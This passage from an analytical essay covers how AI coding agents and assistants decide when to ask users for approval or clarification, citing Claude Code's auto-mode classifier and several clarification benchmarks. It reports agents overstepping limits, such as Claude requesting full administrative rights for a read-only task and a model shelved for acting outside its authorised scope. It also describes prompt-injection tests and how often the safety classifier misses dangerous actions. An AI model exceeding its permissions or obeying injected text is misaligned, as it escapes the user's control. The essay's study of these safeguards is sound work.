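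Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The testers who saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic ran the study before making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. But a difference of 794 commands out of 1,053 is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

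The value of a permission request is the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the chance that the action is harmful and the chance that the user will notice the harm. If users notice 13.6% of dangerous actions, the harm has to be more than seven times as large to justify an interruption as it would if they noticed all of them. If they notice 5%, it has to be 20 times as large.

Extra permission requests can therefore make people less safe. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of them dangerous. If it asks about all 100 and the user catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the user stops 0.1 of them on average. If it asks only about the ten riskiest, including both dangerous ones, and the user catches 17%, the average is 0.34. The user still misses most of the dangerous actions, but stops more than three times as many with a tenth of the interruptions.

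People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve a larger decision. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. The 39% suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some of the rejected plans were no doubt unhelpful rather than dangerous.

### What Claude Code now does without asking

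In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The system sorts actions largely by how much damage they could do.

| Type of action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Runs without review, because it changes nothing |
| Editing files within the project | Runs without review, because the user can inspect the changes through version control |
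| Running commands, using the web or outside services, changing files elsewhere | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the action |
| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier has instructions never to approve it; the user must leave auto mode or do it themselves |
| Anything covered by the user's own "deny" or "ask" rules | Claude Code blocks it or asks the user, before the classifier sees it |

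Edits to project files can go unchecked by the same calculation as for undo, since version control makes an unwanted edit easy to reverse. The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, including actions that destroy data, weaken security or affect other people's work. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

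Users can add rules and exceptions. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current project as trusted. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation can also list other code repositories, storage and web domains as trusted. Users can switch modes during a session, for example to approve each action by hand or to have Claude Code plan before it changes anything.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

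### How well a classifier can enforce permission

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Human review would have added little in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

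Permission is harder to use as a fixed limit when software has to infer what the user has permitted. In Tang and colleagues' model, the ledger records what the user has authorised. In Claude Code, the classifier often has to infer this from ordinary requests, so the permission test depends on the kind of uncertain judgement about the user's wishes that it was supposed to exclude. Even an absolute ban on sending secrets outside works only if the classifier recognises the action. Before Anthropic announced that ban, the classifier had missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. An explicit ledger would avoid much of this guesswork, but users would have to spell out their permissions in more detail or answer more requests.

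Anthropic could have chosen a stricter classifier, but that might have brought back the approval prompts that people had stopped reading. Its review has two stages, a quick filter that errs towards blocking and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut wrong blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval by hand when it reaches its limit of 20 blocks, which would take about 235 ordinary actions with the quick filter alone and about 5,000 with both stages.

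Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, although less conclusively. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

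### Instructions from someone other than the user

An agent also reads emails, web pages and files written by people who have no authority over it. If an email to the user says "cancel all of Friday's meetings", the agent should treat this as information about what the sender wrote, not as permission. Prompt injection is an attempt to take control of an agent through such text.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against 72 attacks of this kind, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Almost all of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves, and the test can't show how much the classifier contributed.

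In tests of Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, attacks on the GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review, a mode that checks actions before they run. At least in these tests, a reviewer can prevent many of the actions that a less resistant model would otherwise take.

### Models that stay within their authority

A reviewer has less to catch if the agent stays within its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects Auto-review and other restrictions. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and sometimes acted without asking. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior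 Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Developers who reward a model for finishing tasks despite obstacles therefore need to check how it responds when the obstacle is a missing permission.

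### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users tend to supervise agents by interrupting them. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

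Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That fits the figures, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

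Human involvement was less common in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and watching is tiring too. These figures don't measure how closely people paid attention while the agent worked.

Letting the user interrupt the software works for actions that take a while or that the user can reverse. For example, a programmer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But an email to the wrong client is sent before anyone can react, so the user has to approve it first.

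## Learning from each user when to step in

Each time a user approves, rejects or interrupts an action, the software gets some evidence about when that person wants help. Horvitz designed LookOut to collect such evidence from ordinary work. LookOut saved a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar or a scheduling tool within a fixed time of reading it, and as irrelevant otherwise. Users could set a training schedule for LookOut to periodically update its classifier and its estimate of how long they read a message before scheduling something.

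These labels require no effort from the user, but some will be wrong. Someone who already knows they are free on Thursday may not open the calendar, even though they would have liked an appointment, and someone else may open it to check a different meeting. Horvitz doesn't explain how LookOut labelled a message after opening the calendar itself. If it labelled those messages as relevant, its guesses would have been recorded as correct even when they were wrong.

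How much a program gains by learning about one person depends on how much people differ. Mozannar and colleagues compared two models that predict whether a programmer will accept a Copilot suggestion. The first was tested on programmers who were not in its training data. The second was given the programmer's identity and had been trained on that programmer's other sessions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the first model ranked the accepted one higher 78% of the time, and the second 79.5% of the time. The gain may be small because both models already used the programmer's last five actions.

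### What silence leaves out

LookOut could detect when users did its job by hand, so if it stayed silent and the user then opened the calendar, it had a record of its mistake. An assistant that offers explanations or advice often has no such record. As Tang and colleagues point out, it can observe that a user rejected a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it can't observe whether the user needed help.

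Researchers call this kind of one-sided feedback "apple tasting" because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) define it as a setting where the learner sees the correct answer only after predicting "yes".

Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 emails. It offers to create an appointment for the 100 that mention a date, and the user accepts 80 of these offers. It makes no offer for the other 900, although the user would have welcomed help with 45 of them. The user therefore wanted help with 125 emails, or 12.5%. A figure calculated from the assistant's records would be different, and would depend on how the assistant treats the 900 emails for which it made no offer.

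| Treatment of the 900 emails | Estimated share of emails where the user wants help | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80 of 100, or 80% | Too forward |
| Count them all as unwanted | 80 of 1,000, or 8% | Too quiet |

If the assistant leaves out the 900 emails without a date, it has no examples of such emails and may assume that the 80% applies to them too. With the running example's thresholds, it would then ask about all 900, and 855 of those questions would be needless. If it counts all 900 as cases where help was unwanted, it will learn never to offer help with an email that doesn't mention a date.

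Bad luck can also make an assistant permanently stop offering help. Suppose a user wants help with 40% of emails from clients but accepts only one of the first five offers. The assistant estimates 20%, below the 27% at which asking becomes worthwhile, so it stops offering. Over the next 100 client emails, the user wants help with about 40 and gets none, and the estimate stays at 20% because the assistant makes no new offers to learn from. An assistant that decides after five offers would make this mistake with such a user about a third of the time.

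The opposite mistake, overestimating how often the user wants help, corrects itself. If the user wants help with only 10% of newsletters but happens to accept two of the first five offers, the assistant keeps asking. If the user then accepts one of the next ten, the estimate falls to 20% and the assistant stops. An assistant that gets feedback only when it offers help therefore tends to offer it too rarely.

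Raman and colleagues worked out how one-sided feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes when some rule available to it is always right. If the learner sees every correct answer, the expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to the number of cases. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow with the square root of the number of cases. When that happens, an assistant that handles four times as many emails will make about twice as many mistakes, whereas full feedback would keep the total below a fixed limit.

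### Trial offers, later questions and corrections

The oldest remedy is to occasionally make an offer that the estimate doesn't justify. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) describes the version by Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied apple tasting. Their method randomly changes some "no" predictions to "yes", and does so less often over time.

In the client example, the assistant might still offer help with one email in ten. If the user accepted four of the ten trial offers over 100 emails, the record would be five acceptances in 15 offers, or 33%, and the assistant would start asking again. By then, it would have asked the user six needless questions.

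Trial offers are more disruptive when people rarely want help. If the assistant made trial offers on 5% of the 900 emails without a date, it would make 45 offers, about 43 of them unwanted. But it has to keep making some trial offers to detect changes in a user's habits. A trial should only be an offer, because no user wants an agent to email a client just to find out whether the user would have objected.

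The assistant could instead ask at the end of the day whether the user would have liked help with a few of the emails it left alone. This avoids interrupting the user during a task, but they may no longer remember what they wanted. Like BusyBody's questions about how busy people were, it also depends on people answering. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that learn from simulated people, warns that real users may ignore an assistant, give only partial feedback or change their preferences.

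A third remedy is to reweight the records, because the assistant observes some kinds of cases more often than others. Tang and colleagues describe the standard method, inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observed result by the probability that the software would make the offer. The assistant offers help with every email that mentions a date, so each of the 80 acceptances counts once. It offers help with 5% of the others, so each acceptance there counts 20 times. If the user accepts two of the 45 trial offers, the method estimates that the user would accept help with 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 emails in 1,000, close to the true 125.

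This correction adds no interruptions, but it relies on the trial offers. If the assistant never makes an offer below a fixed threshold, there is nothing to reweight. The estimate is also sensitive to luck, since one more acceptance among the 45 would raise it from 12% to 14%. The simple version treats each offer as independent, although an annoying offer may make the user less likely to accept the next.

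### Why acceptance is a poor target

Even a complete record of what users accepted would not show how much the help benefited them. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what would happen if Copilot hid the 52.9% of suggestions that programmers were least likely to accept. Programmers would have accepted 8.7% of the hidden ones. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, Copilot would show 471, and programmers would accept about 179 instead of 225. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%, even though programmers would lose about 46 suggestions they would have used. (The researchers give the new rate as 45.6%, which they expected to be an overestimate.) The filter may still save enough time to be worth having, but we can't tell that from the acceptance rate.

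A program can also raise its acceptance rate by offering less at a time. In another test, Mozannar and colleagues took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution to every possible length, from one token to the whole. They then used a model trained on programmers' decisions to pick the version a programmer was most likely to accept. When the model was given the first line or more of the solution, the version it picked contained only the first fifth or less of the remaining code in over 60 problems, and a single token in at least 40. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so patterns in those suggestions may partly explain the preference for fragments.

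A refusal can be misleading too. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users, lets the user accept an offer, reject it, or ignore it and look for more information first. For example, an assistant might propose a meeting when the user has seen only the first words of an email. The simulated users directly accepted just 16% of the proposals from Gemma, one of the models tested, and most of its proposals came too early. A program that recorded every ignored offer as a refusal would learn not to propose meetings, when it only needed to wait until the user had read the email.

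The software can also change what people want from it. If LookOut reliably makes appointments, its user may stop opening the calendar by hand, and LookOut loses its best source of labels. People also form some preferences only during the conversation. In a simulated shopping task in *Beyond expert users* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions about a dress before looking at the catalogue, including several about pockets, which the shopper had already ruled out. The shopper could answer only some of the questions. She formed many of her preferences later, from the model's detailed descriptions of particular dresses, so her final preferences depended partly on which dresses it described.

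### Whether users can predict software that adapts

Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do. Learning makes that harder, because a user who has worked out when the software steps in may find that it behaves differently next month.

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, measured how much this matters. They asked 23 people to find and click a series of buttons in a modified version of Microsoft Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons and changed as people worked. The researchers set it to contain the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable versions, it showed the eight most recently used buttons, while in the others its contents changed at random, to imitate an algorithm that people can't follow.

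| | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | Random | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a set of tasks | 197 seconds | 177 seconds | 186 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Use of the toolbar when it had the right button | 71% | 86% | 79% | 78% |
| "In control", from 1 to 7 | 3.80 | 4.66 | 3.73 | 4.73 |
| "Frustrating", from 1 to 7 | 3.86 | 2.64 | 3.39 | 3.11 |

Gajos and colleagues expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use of the toolbar, but accuracy mostly mattered more. People worked faster with the more accurate toolbar and found it less frustrating, while predictability had no significant effect on either. They rated a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time as more useful and less frustrating than a predictable one that was right 50% of the time. But predictability raised people's ratings of how in control they felt by a full point, about as much as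 accuracy did.

These results favour learning when mistakes do little harm. A wrong toolbar wasted only a glance, every button was still in its usual place, and each set of tasks took less than five minutes. An agent that usually asks before sending an email, but sometimes doesn't, is a more serious problem because its user can't safely leave it alone, however often it guesses right.

One reply is to let users see and set the policy. LookOut's users could choose its thresholds, and because its training followed a schedule, its behaviour didn't have to change without warning. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* likewise recommends that people be able to understand and correct what an assistant has learned, since they may be uncomfortable if it infers too much too soon.

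Language models make it easier to write a learned policy in words. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), a desktop assistant collects detailed rules from one person's behaviour, and a model then condenses them into a short list. Each entry connects what the user is trying to do with when they want help, and cites the examples that support it. The model is instructed not to treat frequent use of an application as a preference. A user could check such a list much more easily than the weights in LookOut's classifier, but the list is useful only if the assistant follows it.

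### Whether agents remember how a user wants to be consulted

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Bother Me Again?* with a benchmark called MemPABench. It covers 14 choices about how an agent works with its user, such as whether it may send messages without approval, whether it contacts the user unprompted, and whether it asks for missing details one at a time, all together or not at all. Many of the choices are adapted from *PrefIx* (2026), an earlier benchmark for single tasks. For each choice, a user has one setting for work and one for personal life, which sometimes differ, so there are 28 settings per user.

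The four users were language-model simulations based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names and places changed so that agents couldn't recognise them. Each agent worked with each user for 94 sessions over four months. The users never stated their settings and only reacted to what the agent did. In five further sessions, something went wrong and the user changed a preference, for example by insisting on approval after the agent sent a message too early.

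The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with four kinds of memory. One was a file of notes that the agent read in full every time. The other three stored past exchanges, or facts extracted from them, and retrieved the entries most similar to the user's latest message.

| What the agent had | Correct settings | Correct in both work and personal life, where they differ | Correct both before and after a change |
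|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval, three systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| File of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct setting, given directly | Nearly 100% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After four months, an agent with a file of notes got about 17 of the 28 settings right, compared with 14 for an agent with no memory. Retrieval didn't help. Choosing at random would get 45.2% of the settings right.

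Retrieval failed because it searched by topic. A message about a budget brings back earlier messages about budgets, not the user's complaint about an unwanted reminder. In one case, all four memories contained such a complaint, but only the agent with the file saw it before deciding whether to contact the user again. In a sample of what the agents were shown, the retrieved text contained a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file.

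A different weakness of the file was that it often kept a preference but not the context where it applied. One user asked for one task at a time in a personal session, and agents then applied this preference at work, where the user wanted everything organised in a single reply.

Even when given the correct setting directly, agents struggled to carry out five of the settings, including both that required them to ask for missing details. They mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. Across these five, agents chose the right setting 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies followed it well.

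Li and colleagues tested the agents with only four users, all simulated by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also scored the replies. Most preferences came up in just three sessions, so an attentive human assistant might have missed some of them too. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the researchers made sure the user had a natural way to react to whatever the agent chose, including when it did nothing. The agents therefore largely avoided the problem of one-sided feedback.

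Giving an agent more of a user's history may reduce needless questions more than it helps the agent notice the necessary ones. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, agents with more history asked fewer questions, and fewer of those questions were already answered in the history. But they were no better at recognising what the history left unresolved. They improved at this when the researchers added a step before each task that required them to look for ambiguities the history couldn't settle and ask the user about them.

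## How well language-model agents judge when to ask

Remembering how a user likes to be consulted helps an agent only if it also recognises when a new task calls for a question. The problem was smaller for LookOut, which made one guess about one email, and whose usual mistake was to open a window that the user then had to close. A language-model agent may take a hundred steps to carry out a request as open as "put together the quarterly report", and nobody can list in advance everything the user might have meant.

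Early mistakes also spoil later work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 steps building a table by calendar quarter before it finds that the user meant fiscal quarters. Small risks also add up, since an agent that makes five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

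LookOut could also do nothing and leave the user no worse off. But doing nothing doesn't help someone who has requested a report, so a language-model agent usually has to choose between asking and proceeding on an assumption.

Since 2025, researchers have built several benchmarks to test how well agents judge when to ask. In those where agents can get answers, a simulated user answers truthfully and immediately, and never gets annoyed. The results therefore capture the benefits of asking much more fully than drawbacks such as delay and annoyance.

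### Single requests with something missing

The simplest test uses a single message. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had a language model write requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information, then sent 500 of them to 25 models. Another model graded each reply out of 10, deducting four points, for example, if the reply's questions missed the most important unknown.

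The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10% because they almost never asked. The newest models, GPT-5 (with and without extended reasoning), Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%.

Every request in this test needed a question, so the scores measure only failures to ask. A model that asked about everything could have done well. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer an immediate answer based on reasonable assumptions.

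One older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67%. Almost any addition to the request lowered its score, including an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Whether a model asks may therefore depend on incidental wording.

### Questions during longer tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) presents 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of faults in real programs. The researchers removed one or two details from each task, then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether the missing details mattered. In some versions the agents always failed, and in others they reliably worked out what was missing.

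The agents then tried the tasks with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. In this table, a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | MCP-Atlas: success without and with the tool | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: success without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
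| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt (1.7 compared with 0.8), so many of its questions were probably unnecessary. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same readiness to ask gave GPT-5.2 the largest gain and the highest score. How often a model asks can't by itself show whether it asks too much, because that depends on how often a question is necessary for the task.

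### Gaps that appear only once work has begun

A careful reader could find many of those gaps in the request itself. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues designed gaps that mostly surface during the work. For example, an agent asked to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database might find that nothing defines "quick". The benchmark has 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, each with three to five gaps. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing detail if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

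Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it resolves. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall, 8% precision and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

| Model | Database queries: success with full information, and when the agent had to ask | Gaps resolved | Software repairs: success with full information, and when the agent had to ask | Gaps resolved |
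|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 14% | 67% → 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 23% | 67% → 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 59% | 85% → 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 61% | 69% → 9% | 35% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the best scores are 38% for queries and 12% for repairs.)

These falls look so severe partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and one with a 90% chance would do so in 66%. The share of gaps resolved is a better measure of the agents' judgment, but it was still poor. No model resolved even 40% of the gaps in the software tasks.

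Ask-F1 is also only loosely related to task success. In the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest success rate. About three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant, which lowered its Ask-F1 but did not stop it from completing tasks. Whether those questions were worth asking depends on how much they burdened the colleague, but Ask-F1 treats every irrelevant question as equally bad and every gap as equally important.

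In a further test, Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks and ask questions, but could not access the databases or supporting information. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most gaps of this kind.

### Telling agents to ask more or less

If agents ask too little, a developer can tell them to ask more. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on data-science tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one clear task, the agent had to predict "count", the number of bicycles hired. In the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed that column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value". They made 51 pairs of this kind and another 61 in which the ambiguous version left out how the predictions would be scored.

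The study tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agents had no way to ask, they predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. This error rate is unsurprising, since guessing between two plausible columns would be wrong about half the time. The agents' real failure was not disclosing their guess. They could have stated their assumption in one sentence without interrupting the user, but at most 4% of their final answers mentioned the ambiguity in a way that would have let the user correct it.

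When the agents could ask one question after looking at the data but before building a model, wrong choices fell to between 2% and 24%. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.61 out of 1 on the clear tasks and 0.32 on the ambiguous ones. Being able to ask raised its average on the ambiguous tasks to 0.52.

Stoisser and colleagues then compared instructions that encouraged questions with instructions that discouraged them. When encouraged, agents asked about most ambiguous tasks, but also about many clear ones. In the clear versions of the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. Discouraging questions reduced both needless and useful ones. When the scoring method was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of tasks, and neither GPT model ever asked.

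Under the conservative instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on ambiguous columns, asking for clarification on 94% of the tasks that had one and on none of the clear tasks. The study's conclusion that no combination of model and instructions was well calibrated holds only when tasks with a missing scoring rule are also counted. Two similar columns are visible in the data, whereas an agent has to notice that a scoring rule is missing.

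The agents may also have been right not to ask about scoring in some cases. The chance to ask raised the average score in those tasks by only 0.03 to 0.09. If answering a question were as bad for the user as losing 0.06 of the score, only Gemini 3 Flash would have gained enough to justify asking every time. The answer may still have mattered a great deal in a few tasks, and an agent would ideally recognise those and ask only then.

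Changing the instructions, like moving Lumière's slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more", changes how readily the software interrupts but does not improve its estimate of when the user has something useful to add.

Pu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in LHAW when they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. Each row in this table covers 300 attempts at MCP-Atlas tasks. Progress is the average share of intermediate goals reached. It was 39.3% without questions.

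| What the researchers told the model | Questions asked | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about the user | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is doing other work but can answer | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The model responded sensibly, and the extra questions brought diminishing returns. The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 points each. Increasing the number of questions from 186 to 241 gained only half a point in total, or less than 0.01 points per question. But the instructions for the busy user specified when to interrupt, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can weigh a user's time for itself.

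### How quickly an answer loses its value

In a study published in May 2026, Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of an answer's timing separately from agents' skill in asking. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW, removed the agents' ability to ask, and supplied the missing detail at a set point, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

Each model tried each of its tasks under seven conditions. It had the detail from the start, never got it, or got it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, measured against the number of steps the same model usually took with complete instructions. With three attempts at each task per condition, there were 6,048 runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas.

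The missing detail could be a goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, where a case is one model working on one task.

| Missing detail | Cases | From the start | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
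| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10% point generally came after the first step.

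Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should settle the goal within the first few steps but can leave questions about inputs until later, because success falls more slowly when an input is missing. The MCP-Atlas figures support the advice about inputs only weakly. The value of an answer is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. For a goal, this value drops 74%, from 0.38 when the answer comes 10% of the way through the task to 0.10 at 30%. For an input, it drops 77%, from 0.13 to 0.03. Success appears to fall more slowly for inputs mainly because answers about them add less to begin with. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals kept at least as much of their value as late answers about inputs.

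The samples are also small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for MCP-Atlas goals is a difference of five cases out of 18, and several of those cases are the same task done by different models. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned an input at 10% did better than agents that knew it from the start, which must be partly luck. A separate message may also draw more attention to a detail than a long set of instructions.

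An answer that comes after the midpoint can still help an agent, although according to the paper's abstract, any such answer leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The abstract is right about MCP-Atlas inputs at 90%, where the success rate was 0.25 with the answer and 0.33 without it. But it is wrong about every kind of detail in SWE-Bench Pro, where, for instance, an agent that learned a constraint at 90% had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for one that never learned it. The body of the paper acknowledges this result and finds no sharp cutoff after which answers are useless.

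A late answer can still lead to errors. In one TheAgentCompany task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give all figures in thousands. Some then introduced rounding errors while converting what they had already written.

Gulati and colleagues explain the loss of value with a simple bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here VoI(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. Taken literally, the bound is too strict. If the agent's first action depends on a missing goal, C is 1 after that action, and the bound implies that the answer is worthless even though the agent has lost only one action. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its work. Code can be rewritten, which may be why late answers remained useful in SWE-Bench Pro.

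### When agents ask if left alone

The study also included 300 sessions in which three models could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These sessions can't show that GPT-5.2 is an "over-clarifier", as Gulati and colleagues call it, because every task had something missing and the instructions told the models that important information might be missing. A model that asks in half its sessions on such tasks may well be asking too little. To measure over-asking, the researchers would have needed to include some complete tasks.

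They also conclude that the models asked too late about goals. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, while the clearest evidence for asking early comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, agents that learned a missing goal at any point succeeded in 8% to 12% of cases, compared with 12% for agents that never learned it. Even agents with complete instructions succeeded in only 20% of cases, so the tasks were too hard to show much about timing.

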